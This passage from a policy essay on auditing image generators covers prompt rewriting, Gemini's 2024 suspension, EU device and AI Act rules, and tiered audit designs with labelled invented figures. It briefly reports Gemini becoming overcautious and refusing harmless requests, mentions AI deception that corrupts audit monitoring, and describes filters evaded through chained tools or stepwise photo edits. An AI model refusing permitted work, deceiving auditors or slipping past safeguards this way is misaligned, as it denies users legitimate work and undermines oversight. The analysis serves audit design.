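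An automatic counter would have been a poor substitute for human counting, because it found none of the requested objects in 39 per cent of FLUX.2 klein's crowded pictures. Human counting costs more, so auditors should reserve it for uses where the number of objects matters. A wrong number of apples would spoil an arithmetic worksheet but hardly matter in a fantasy illustration.

### How an application changes the results

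In many applications, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. Peinl tested the effect on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with requests for people in various jobs. Without rewriting, 25 per cent of the people in the images were non-white. With four language models rewriting the requests, the share was between 47 and 57 per cent, although the image generator's weights were the same. Each set contained only about 60 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

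Rewriting prompts can also make stereotypes worse. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight image generators with 1,024 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The generators that used a language model to interpret prompts produced pictures that matched the prompts better but showed more bias. The developers' standing instructions to the language model were part of the cause, because they could lead it to add a gender the user had not mentioned. When the researchers replaced these with instructions to avoid stereotypes, bias fell, and one generator's score on a standard test of how well pictures match prompts hardly changed (from 0.877 to 0.874).

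That is good evidence that fit carries over better than bias when only the instructions change, at least for short requests. Fit is less likely to hold for long requests. In Peinl's experiment, the language models often altered detailed prompts, and one request for a soldier produced two pictures of people with bird heads.

An auditor who can use only the finished product may not know that it rewrites prompts. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL·E favoured women, whereas its predecessor DALL·E 2 had drawn very few in Luccioni and colleagues' study. Hammad and Sowah noticed during their experiment that OpenAI was changing their prompts, which may explain the result. Luccioni and colleagues could not rule out hidden changes either, or be sure that they had used the same model every day.

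Rewriting prompts also affects copying. When Majhi and Bagchi randomly changed the prompts, they could no longer detect about two thirds of the copies they had confirmed. An application that rewrites requests may therefore copy less than its base model, but the pictures are presumably still stored in the weights, so another application could reproduce them.

Retraining changes the model itself. Luccioni and colleagues tested 11 popular systems that all started from Stable Diffusion and found that their pictures differed in diversity by sex and ethnicity. Retraining also introduces new pictures that the model could copy, and the risk of copying is probably greatest with small collections. In one of Majhi and Bagchi's experiments, a small model trained from scratch on 200 pictures copied them in 401 of its 500 outputs, but copying nearly stopped with 1,000. These numbers don't apply directly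 to retraining a large model, but a hospital that retrains one on patients' X-rays has good reason to test for copying again.

### Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had complained about racially inaccurate pictures of historical figures, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Widely shared examples included pictures of Black German soldiers in the Second World War.

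Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people for requests such as football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, the model had also become much too cautious and refused harmless requests.

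The function used Imagen 2 as its base model. Auditors who tested Imagen 2 alone might have found too little variety, the problem Google was trying to avoid, but they would have missed any errors that came from the tuning. Gemini might even have scored well in an audit that used a list of occupations. Auditors could have found the fault only by asking the finished product for images of people in a particular historical setting.

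Google did not explain how it had tuned the function, so the case doesn't prove that rewritten prompts were to blame. But Peinl's experiment shows that rewriting can cause this kind of error. One language model rewrote a request for a king of England so that three of the four monarchs requested were women. Most of the historical requests in the experiment still came out correctly, so a provider can add variety without routinely making such mistakes.

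Google stopped the Gemini app from generating pictures of people. Raghavan described the app as separate from the underlying models. The fault had appeared in that app, and withdrawing Imagen 2 everywhere could have disrupted products that did not have the fault.

### Which tests to repeat

An application's operator should not have to repeat every test if someone has already audited the base model. The table sorts the tests by what could change their results.

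| Property | Once for each version of the base model | For each system | In each deployment setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction of people | Tendencies without prompt rewriting | Results after rewriting, including historical requests | Comparison with a suitable local benchmark, using typical requests |
| Harmful requests | What published weights produce without filters | Refusals with filters on, for every function; refusals of harmless requests | Harms specific to the users; false alarms in their work |
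| Training pictures | Copies from the original training data | Copies after retraining; effect of filters and rewriting | Usually nothing more, unless the operator adds its own pictures |
| Fit to the request | Basic abilities, such as counting | Effect of rewriting on long and short requests | Accuracy on the actual task |

The tests in the first column have to be run once for each version, because a newer model may be worse, as SDXL was. Even then, the results are only a starting point. If a base model draws few women, the developer of an application knows what to correct, but an auditor still has to check whether the correction worked.

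A system that only makes pictures from text needs fewer tests than one that can also edit and combine photographs. *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models* (Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2023) found social biases when people used Stable Diffusion to edit or classify pictures, so a test of newly generated pictures does not cover those functions.

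The last column matters because a filter that works well for the public can be useless for medical work, as Stable Diffusion's was for generating X-rays. A German careers service and an American one could also use the same system but need different benchmarks.

Some tests are cheap enough to repeat in every setting, even if providers object to the cost, since Gupta and Brown made their 8,000 pictures on an ordinary consumer graphics card. Human raters and specialists such as radiologists cost more, so operators with similar users and tasks should be able to share results.

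### How device law reuses evidence

The MDR ties clinical evidence to a device's intended purpose, but Annex XIV lets a manufacturer rely on data about another device if the two have equivalent technical, biological and clinical characteristics. Among other requirements, both devices must be used for the same clinical condition or purpose, in similar patients, and by the same kind of user. The manufacturer also needs enough access to the other device's data to justify the claim of equivalence.

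Audit results for image generators could carry over on terms similar to those for medical devices. A company that makes illustrations for newspapers could reuse the refusal rates from a competitor's audit if both companies used the same weights, filters, prompt rewriting and functions, and had similar customers. Proving that the systems match would be hard when a provider keeps its prompt-rewriting instructions secret or changes them without notice. In that case, the company should have to run the tests itself.

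Clinical evidence also covers what happens to patients, whereas nearly all of these audits examine only the pictures. Alvero and colleagues tested the effect on viewers in a hiring experiment in which 570 people assessed job candidates. Those who had first seen very attractive AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to the same real candidates, while retouched photographs had no such effect. This is useful evidence for a recruitment website that shows generated people, but it would hardly justify the same precautions in a video game.

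## A worked set of audit tiers for image generators

Applications can share some test results but not others, so audit tiers must specify who undergoes which tests and how strict those tests are. Researchers have proposed ways to divide this work for language models and for the most capable AI systems. EU legislators once drafted a rule that would have treated most general-purpose systems as high-risk.

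### Layers of audit and levels of confidence

*Auditing large language models* (2023), by Mökander and colleagues, divides auditing into three layers. In a governance audit, auditors examine the developer's procedures, incentives and quality management, with full access to documents and staff. In a model audit, they test the trained model before anyone adapts it, with access to the model and its training data. In an application audit, they check that a product's purpose is lawful and suits the model's known limits, and then monitor the product's effects on people.

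Mökander and colleagues would limit model audits to properties that matter socially, that auditors can measure, and that predictably affect later applications. An image generator's ability to count objects probably qualifies. Its tendency to draw men or women is a weaker candidate, because an application that rewrites prompts can reverse it. They also considered governance audits for companies that build applications, but thought the number of companies would make these hard to carry out.

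*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how confident the auditors can be in their conclusions. It covers "frontier" developers, whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

| Level of assurance | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Deliberate concealment; practices that differ from the documents |
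| Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, test logs, incident records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | All models, processes and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| Very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

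In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only the limited level was achievable immediately. They recommended it for all frontier AI, with the moderate level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from such audits.

The levels describe how hard it would be to mislead the auditors, which is separate from how dangerous a product is. A limited audit would have had little chance of exposing PIP's silicone fraud, because auditors at that level accept most of the company's statements without checking them. A regulator also could not use the frontier definition to choose which image generators to audit, because people can still make deepfakes with the first version of Stable Diffusion, which is far behind the best models.

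### The rule that the AI Act dropped

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI systems by their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, adopted a negotiating position that added such rules. A general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as part of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. In applying those requirements, the system's possible uses would count as its intended purpose.

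A general image generator would almost certainly have met this test, because another company could build it into a tool for reading scans or assessing job applicants. As concessions to providers, the draft let them assess their own compliance without a notified body and had the Commission first adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems.

Providers could also avoid the rule by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. Hardly any provider of a popular general system could honestly have met that condition.

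The negotiators seem to have traded the rule away rather than rejected it on its merits. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) recounts that Parliament proposed its own tiered duties for foundation models (base models with many uses) in June 2023. In December 2023 the two institutions merged their positions into the present duties for general-purpose models. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for rules on general-purpose AI.

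Broad rules also met strong opposition. In November 2022 the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained that such rules went against the logic of a risk-based law. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a system without a specific purpose does not fit easily into any risk category. They add that France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the states that challenged Parliament's approach, and that agreement came only after 36 hours of talks.

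Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk* describes one compromise discussed that autumn, which would have imposed auditing duties on providers of the most powerful models. The final law requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and test them against attacks.

Part of the dropped rule may be returning. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads it, a broadly marketed multi-purpose system is presumed to have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them in all its materials. On this reading, a single sentence in the terms of use would not be enough. If the final guidelines keep this approach, the provider of a general image generator will have to exclude high-risk purposes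 consistently in its advertising, instructions and contracts, or accept the high-risk duties.

### Three designs for four deployments

Suppose four organisations use the same base model:

- A hospital reconstructs patients' scans with it, and radiologists read the results.
- A newspaper's picture desk makes illustrations, and an editor approves each one.
- A stock-picture library lets contributors make pictures and sell them.
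- A public chatbot lets anyone make pictures or alter photographs they upload.

A regulator could assign audit tiers in at least three ways. In the declared-setting design, each organisation describes its users and purpose, and the description determines the tier. In the worst-use design, the tier depends on the most critical use that anyone can reasonably foresee, as in the Council's draft. In the shared-audit design, auditors test the base model once, and each organisation undergoes a smaller audit of its own setting.

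The shared-audit design needs a rule for the smaller audits, which should be based on facts an inspector can check. A setting could be in the strict tier if people rely on the pictures as evidence about a real person or event, or if the public can make realistic alterations to photographs of strangers. Other settings could be in the standard tier if realistic pictures can leave the setting, and in the basic tier if not. The tier could drop one step if an accountable professional checks every picture and can notice the important faults.

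| Deployment | Declared setting | Worst foreseeable use | Shared audit plus setting audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool | Strict | Strict | Strict |
| Newspaper | Strict | Strict | Standard |
| Stock-picture library | Basic | Strict | Standard |
| Public chatbot | Basic | Strict | Strict |

The declared-setting column shows the tiers that result if the regulator reserves strict audits for settings that sound sensitive. The chatbot then falls in the lowest tier, although it is open to everyone and nobody checks its pictures. The worst-use design puts all four in the same tier because they share a model that someone could use for diagnosis.

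The newspaper moves down a tier because its editors check the pictures and can see when an illustration looks like a photograph of a real attack. Radiologists also check the hospital's scans, but they cannot see a tumour that the software has removed, so the hospital stays in its tier.

### What each audit contains

The table below shows the full shared-audit design. The strict, standard and basic audits cover only the deployment setting, because the shared audit has already covered the model.

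| Audit | Tests | Auditor | Access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared audit of the base model and the provider's filters | Harmful requests with and without filters; copies of training pictures; depiction of people; basic accuracy; survival of marks | Independent organisation assigned by the regulator | Model with filters that auditors can switch off; training data; prompt-rewriting instructions; staff interviews | Every new version; monthly repeat tests through ordinary accounts |
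| Strict setting audit | Everything in the standard audit; harms specific to the setting, such as missing tumours or undressed strangers; long sequences of requests | Independent organisation; a notified body if the tool is a medical device | Finished product, filter settings, usage records and incident reports | Before launch and every year; unannounced tests in between |
| Standard setting audit | Typical requests; refusals of harmless requests; labels and marks on exported pictures | Independent organisation, for a fifth of deployers each year | Test account, instructions and complaints | At least once every five years |
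| Basic setting audit | Who can use the tool, what they can upload and where the pictures go | Deployer, with random checks by the regulator | Deployer's own records | At launch and whenever one of these facts changes |

The shared audit should provide roughly the moderate level of assurance, because auditors have to confirm that the model they tested is the one people use. That level would be excessive for a newspaper, whose auditor mainly needs a test account and a few hundred pictures.

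The hospital tool also remains subject to device law. A single notified body may assess it under both the MDR and the AI Act only if the authorities have designated that body under both laws, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. The shared audit could supply evidence about the model, but the notified body would still have to test the reconstructed scans.

### How many audits each design needs

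This calculation uses invented numbers to show how much work the designs would create. Suppose 1,000 deployers use one version of a base model: 20 hospitals, 80 newspapers, 850 illustration services (including stock-picture libraries) and 50 public chatbots. A complete audit takes 100 working days, with 80 spent testing the model and 20 testing a strict setting. Auditing a standard setting takes 5 days. The basic tier needs no outside auditor.

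In the declared-setting design, the 20 hospitals and 80 newspapers each need a complete audit. At 100 days per audit, that takes 10,000 days in total. In the worst-use design, all 1,000 deployers need a complete audit, for a total of 100,000 days.

In the shared-audit design, the model tests take 80 days. Strict audits of the hospitals and chatbots take 70 × 20 = 1,400 days. The other 930 deployers are in the standard tier, and auditing a fifth of them each year takes 186 × 5 = 930 days. The total is 2,410 days.

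| Design | Outside audits in a year | Days if auditors repeat the model tests | Days if auditors share one set of model tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared setting | 100 | 10,000 | 2,080 |
| Worst foreseeable use | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,080 |
| Shared audit plus setting audits | 257 | – | 2,410 |

If each auditor works 200 days a year, the worst-use design needs 500 auditors and the shared-audit design needs about 12. At Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate of $300,000 per audit, 1,000 audits would cost $300 million, though audits of small applications should be cheaper than those of frontier systems. The shortage of notified bodies for laboratory tests shows the risk of creating that much work at once.

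Most of the saving comes from sharing the model tests, which a regulator could do in any of the designs. With shared tests, the declared-setting design takes slightly less work than the shared-audit design. The more important difference is that auditors never visit a chatbot under the declared-setting design.

The worst-use design would be much cheaper if all 1,000 deployers used the provider's service unchanged, because a single strict audit might then cover that service. The Council's draft instead avoided the problem by letting providers assess themselves. Self-assessment solves the shortage of auditors but produces little independent evidence.

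### When harm outside the setting dominates

The choice of design also depends on how much harm pictures do after they leave the setting where people made them. For this purpose, a picture leaves its setting when it reaches people without the label or context that its first users had. The expected harm is

H = N[(1 − e)h₁ + e·h₂]

where N is the number of pictures, e is the share that leaves the setting, h₁ is the average harm of a picture inside the setting and h₂ is the average harm of one outside it. Harm outside is greater when e·h₂ is more than (1 − e)h₁. Rearranging gives

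e > h₁ / (h₁ + h₂)

The number of pictures cancels out, so this threshold depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of harm. All the values in the table are again invented, and each deployment makes 100,000 pictures.

| Deployment | h₁ | h₂ | Threshold for e | Assumed e | Harm inside | Harm outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tool | 9 | 1 | 90% | 1% | 891,000 | 1,000 |
| Newspaper | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 5% | 47,500 | 10,000 |
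| Stock-picture library | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5% | 10% | 9,000 | 19,000 |
| Public chatbot | 2 | 6 | 25% | 10% | 180,000 | 60,000 |

With these numbers, outside harm is the main harm only for the stock-picture library. Its auditors should therefore mainly check whether labels and marks survive, while the hospital's auditors should focus on the accuracy of the scans.

Unlike the library's, most of the chatbot's harm occurs inside the setting, for example when a user makes a nude image from a stranger's photograph and the stranger's friends see it in the same app. The declared-setting design fails for the chatbot because the words "general assistant" hide a high h₁, not because the design ignores e, which is why it fails for the library.

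N affects the total harm but not the threshold. A chatbot that made 100 times as many pictures would cause 24 million units of harm, about 27 times as much as the hospital tool. A regulator with few auditors would have good reason to start with the chatbot.

The average outside harm can be substantial even if most escaped pictures are harmless. If one in 1,000 of the library's escaped pictures caused 1,900 units of harm and the rest caused none, h₂ would still be 1.9. The worst-use design in effect assigns 1,900 units of harm to every picture.

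Fry's objection that nobody can calculate some AI harms applies to this formula. No one has reliable values for h₁ and h₂, and it is not obvious how to compare a missed tumour with a false news picture. But a regulator may be able to estimate the ratio between h₁ and h₂. If a picture does about ten times as much harm outside as inside, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the ratio is 100, the threshold is about 1 per cent.

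Auditors could also estimate upper and lower bounds for e. The number of exported pictures is an upper bound. Auditors could get a lower bound by searching public posts for the provider's mark and counting only the unlabelled ones. Neither bound accounts for how many people see each picture, and one widely shared hoax can matter more than thousands that few people see.

### The case for each design

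Wang and colleagues make the best argument for tiering by declared setting. They say that rules for general-purpose models tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A rule that covers both a children's story and a medical scan has to leave out the details that make either of them dangerous. An auditor who tests a tool for one task has a clear target and a known range of inputs, and another auditor can repeat the test. Tests of a model's general abilities are often poor predictors of how it will perform a particular task.

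This argument is convincing for the hospital tool but much weaker for the public chatbot, which has no single task even within its own setting. Tiering by setting therefore gives auditors the least guidance where the declaration is vaguest.

Supporters of the worst-use design can reply that some dangers arise before anyone chooses a deployment setting. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue that training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate sexual images of children. In the jurisdictions they studied, which include the EU, prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities have to wait for harm before they can act. None of these jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

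Schwab and colleagues slightly overstate the point, because filters and later retraining also affect what people can make. They are still right that someone should test for this ability before release, but that requires one demanding test of the base model, not a strict audit of every newspaper that uses it.

The shared-audit design places that test at the developer level because usually only the developer can give access to the training data. EU law already provides a way to pass on some of the results. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which discusses this duty for AI agents, a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model must obtain the model's technical documentation and account for its known limitations when managing risks.

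The main objection to splitting an audit is that safe parts can make an unsafe product. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but helps cause harm when another program links it to several tools. A photo-editing app might likewise block a request to undress someone but allow a series of small changes with the same result. The base model's auditor could then blame the application, while the application's auditor relied on the model's certificate. To prevent this, the setting auditor should always test the finished product and have the power to reopen the shared audit.

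Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, object to the underlying approach because, they argue, regulators can't work backwards from every harm a versatile technology might cause. They would rely mainly on making companies pay for harm. Liability would be a useful addition, but a woman can't sue the company responsible if she can't find out which generator made a fake picture of her.

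On balance, the shared-audit design is the best of the three, as long as the strict tier always covers systems that let the public realistically alter photographs of identifiable people.

### Moving between tiers

A certificate should list the facts it depends on, such as the model version, the filters and who can upload photographs. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when important assumptions no longer hold. For an image generator, only the findings affected by a change should lapse. A new upload button would require new tests of photo editing, but not another search for outputs that copy training pictures.

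Deployers should report within days if they open a tool to the public, let users export pictures or receive several complaints of the same kind. They should also report if the number of pictures generated rises tenfold within a month, a rule that would have covered the surge in Grok's pictures.

The regulator should be able to raise a deployer's tier immediately for three months if there is plausible evidence of serious harm. To make the change permanent, it should have to name the shortcoming and the test that would reveal it; otherwise the old tier would return. A deployer could move down as soon as an auditor confirmed that it had removed the feature responsible, but rewriting the product description would not lower its tier.

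Almost no deepfake variant reaches the AI Act's computation threshold, so audits of retrained base models need a different trigger. Auditors could repeat a short set of tests on each retrained model that someone offers to others, and carry out a full audit if the results have changed by more than chance would explain.

### Wording and disputes

Providers will try to influence their tier through the wording of their intended purpose, as makers of medical software do. The Council's good-faith condition is a useful starting point, but good faith is hard to prove. If a provider excludes a use from the intended purpose, a regulator should accept the exclusion only if the product enforces it. For example, a company that excludes altering strangers' photographs should have to block such requests.

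Some exclusions rule out types of customer, which software cannot easily enforce. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) notes that a provider may make its product less attractive by excluding high-risk uses. Auditors can therefore check whether an exclusion has cost the provider any sales. If a company says its generator is not for news but keeps selling subscriptions to newspapers, the exclusion should not lower its tier.

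Auditors and deployers will still disagree about borderline cases. A deployment should stay in the higher tier while the regulator decides, so that deployers don't gain from delay. The regulator should decide within 30 days, because the provider might replace the model during a longer procedure. It should also publish its reasons so that similar companies can follow them.

Competitors and people shown in harmful pictures should also be able to challenge a deployer's tier. Some would complain without good reason, so the regulator could require them to identify either a false statement in the deployer's description or a picture that the deployer's system will reproduce. The person shown should not have to make another picture as proof, since an auditor can repeat the request with a consenting volunteer's photograph.
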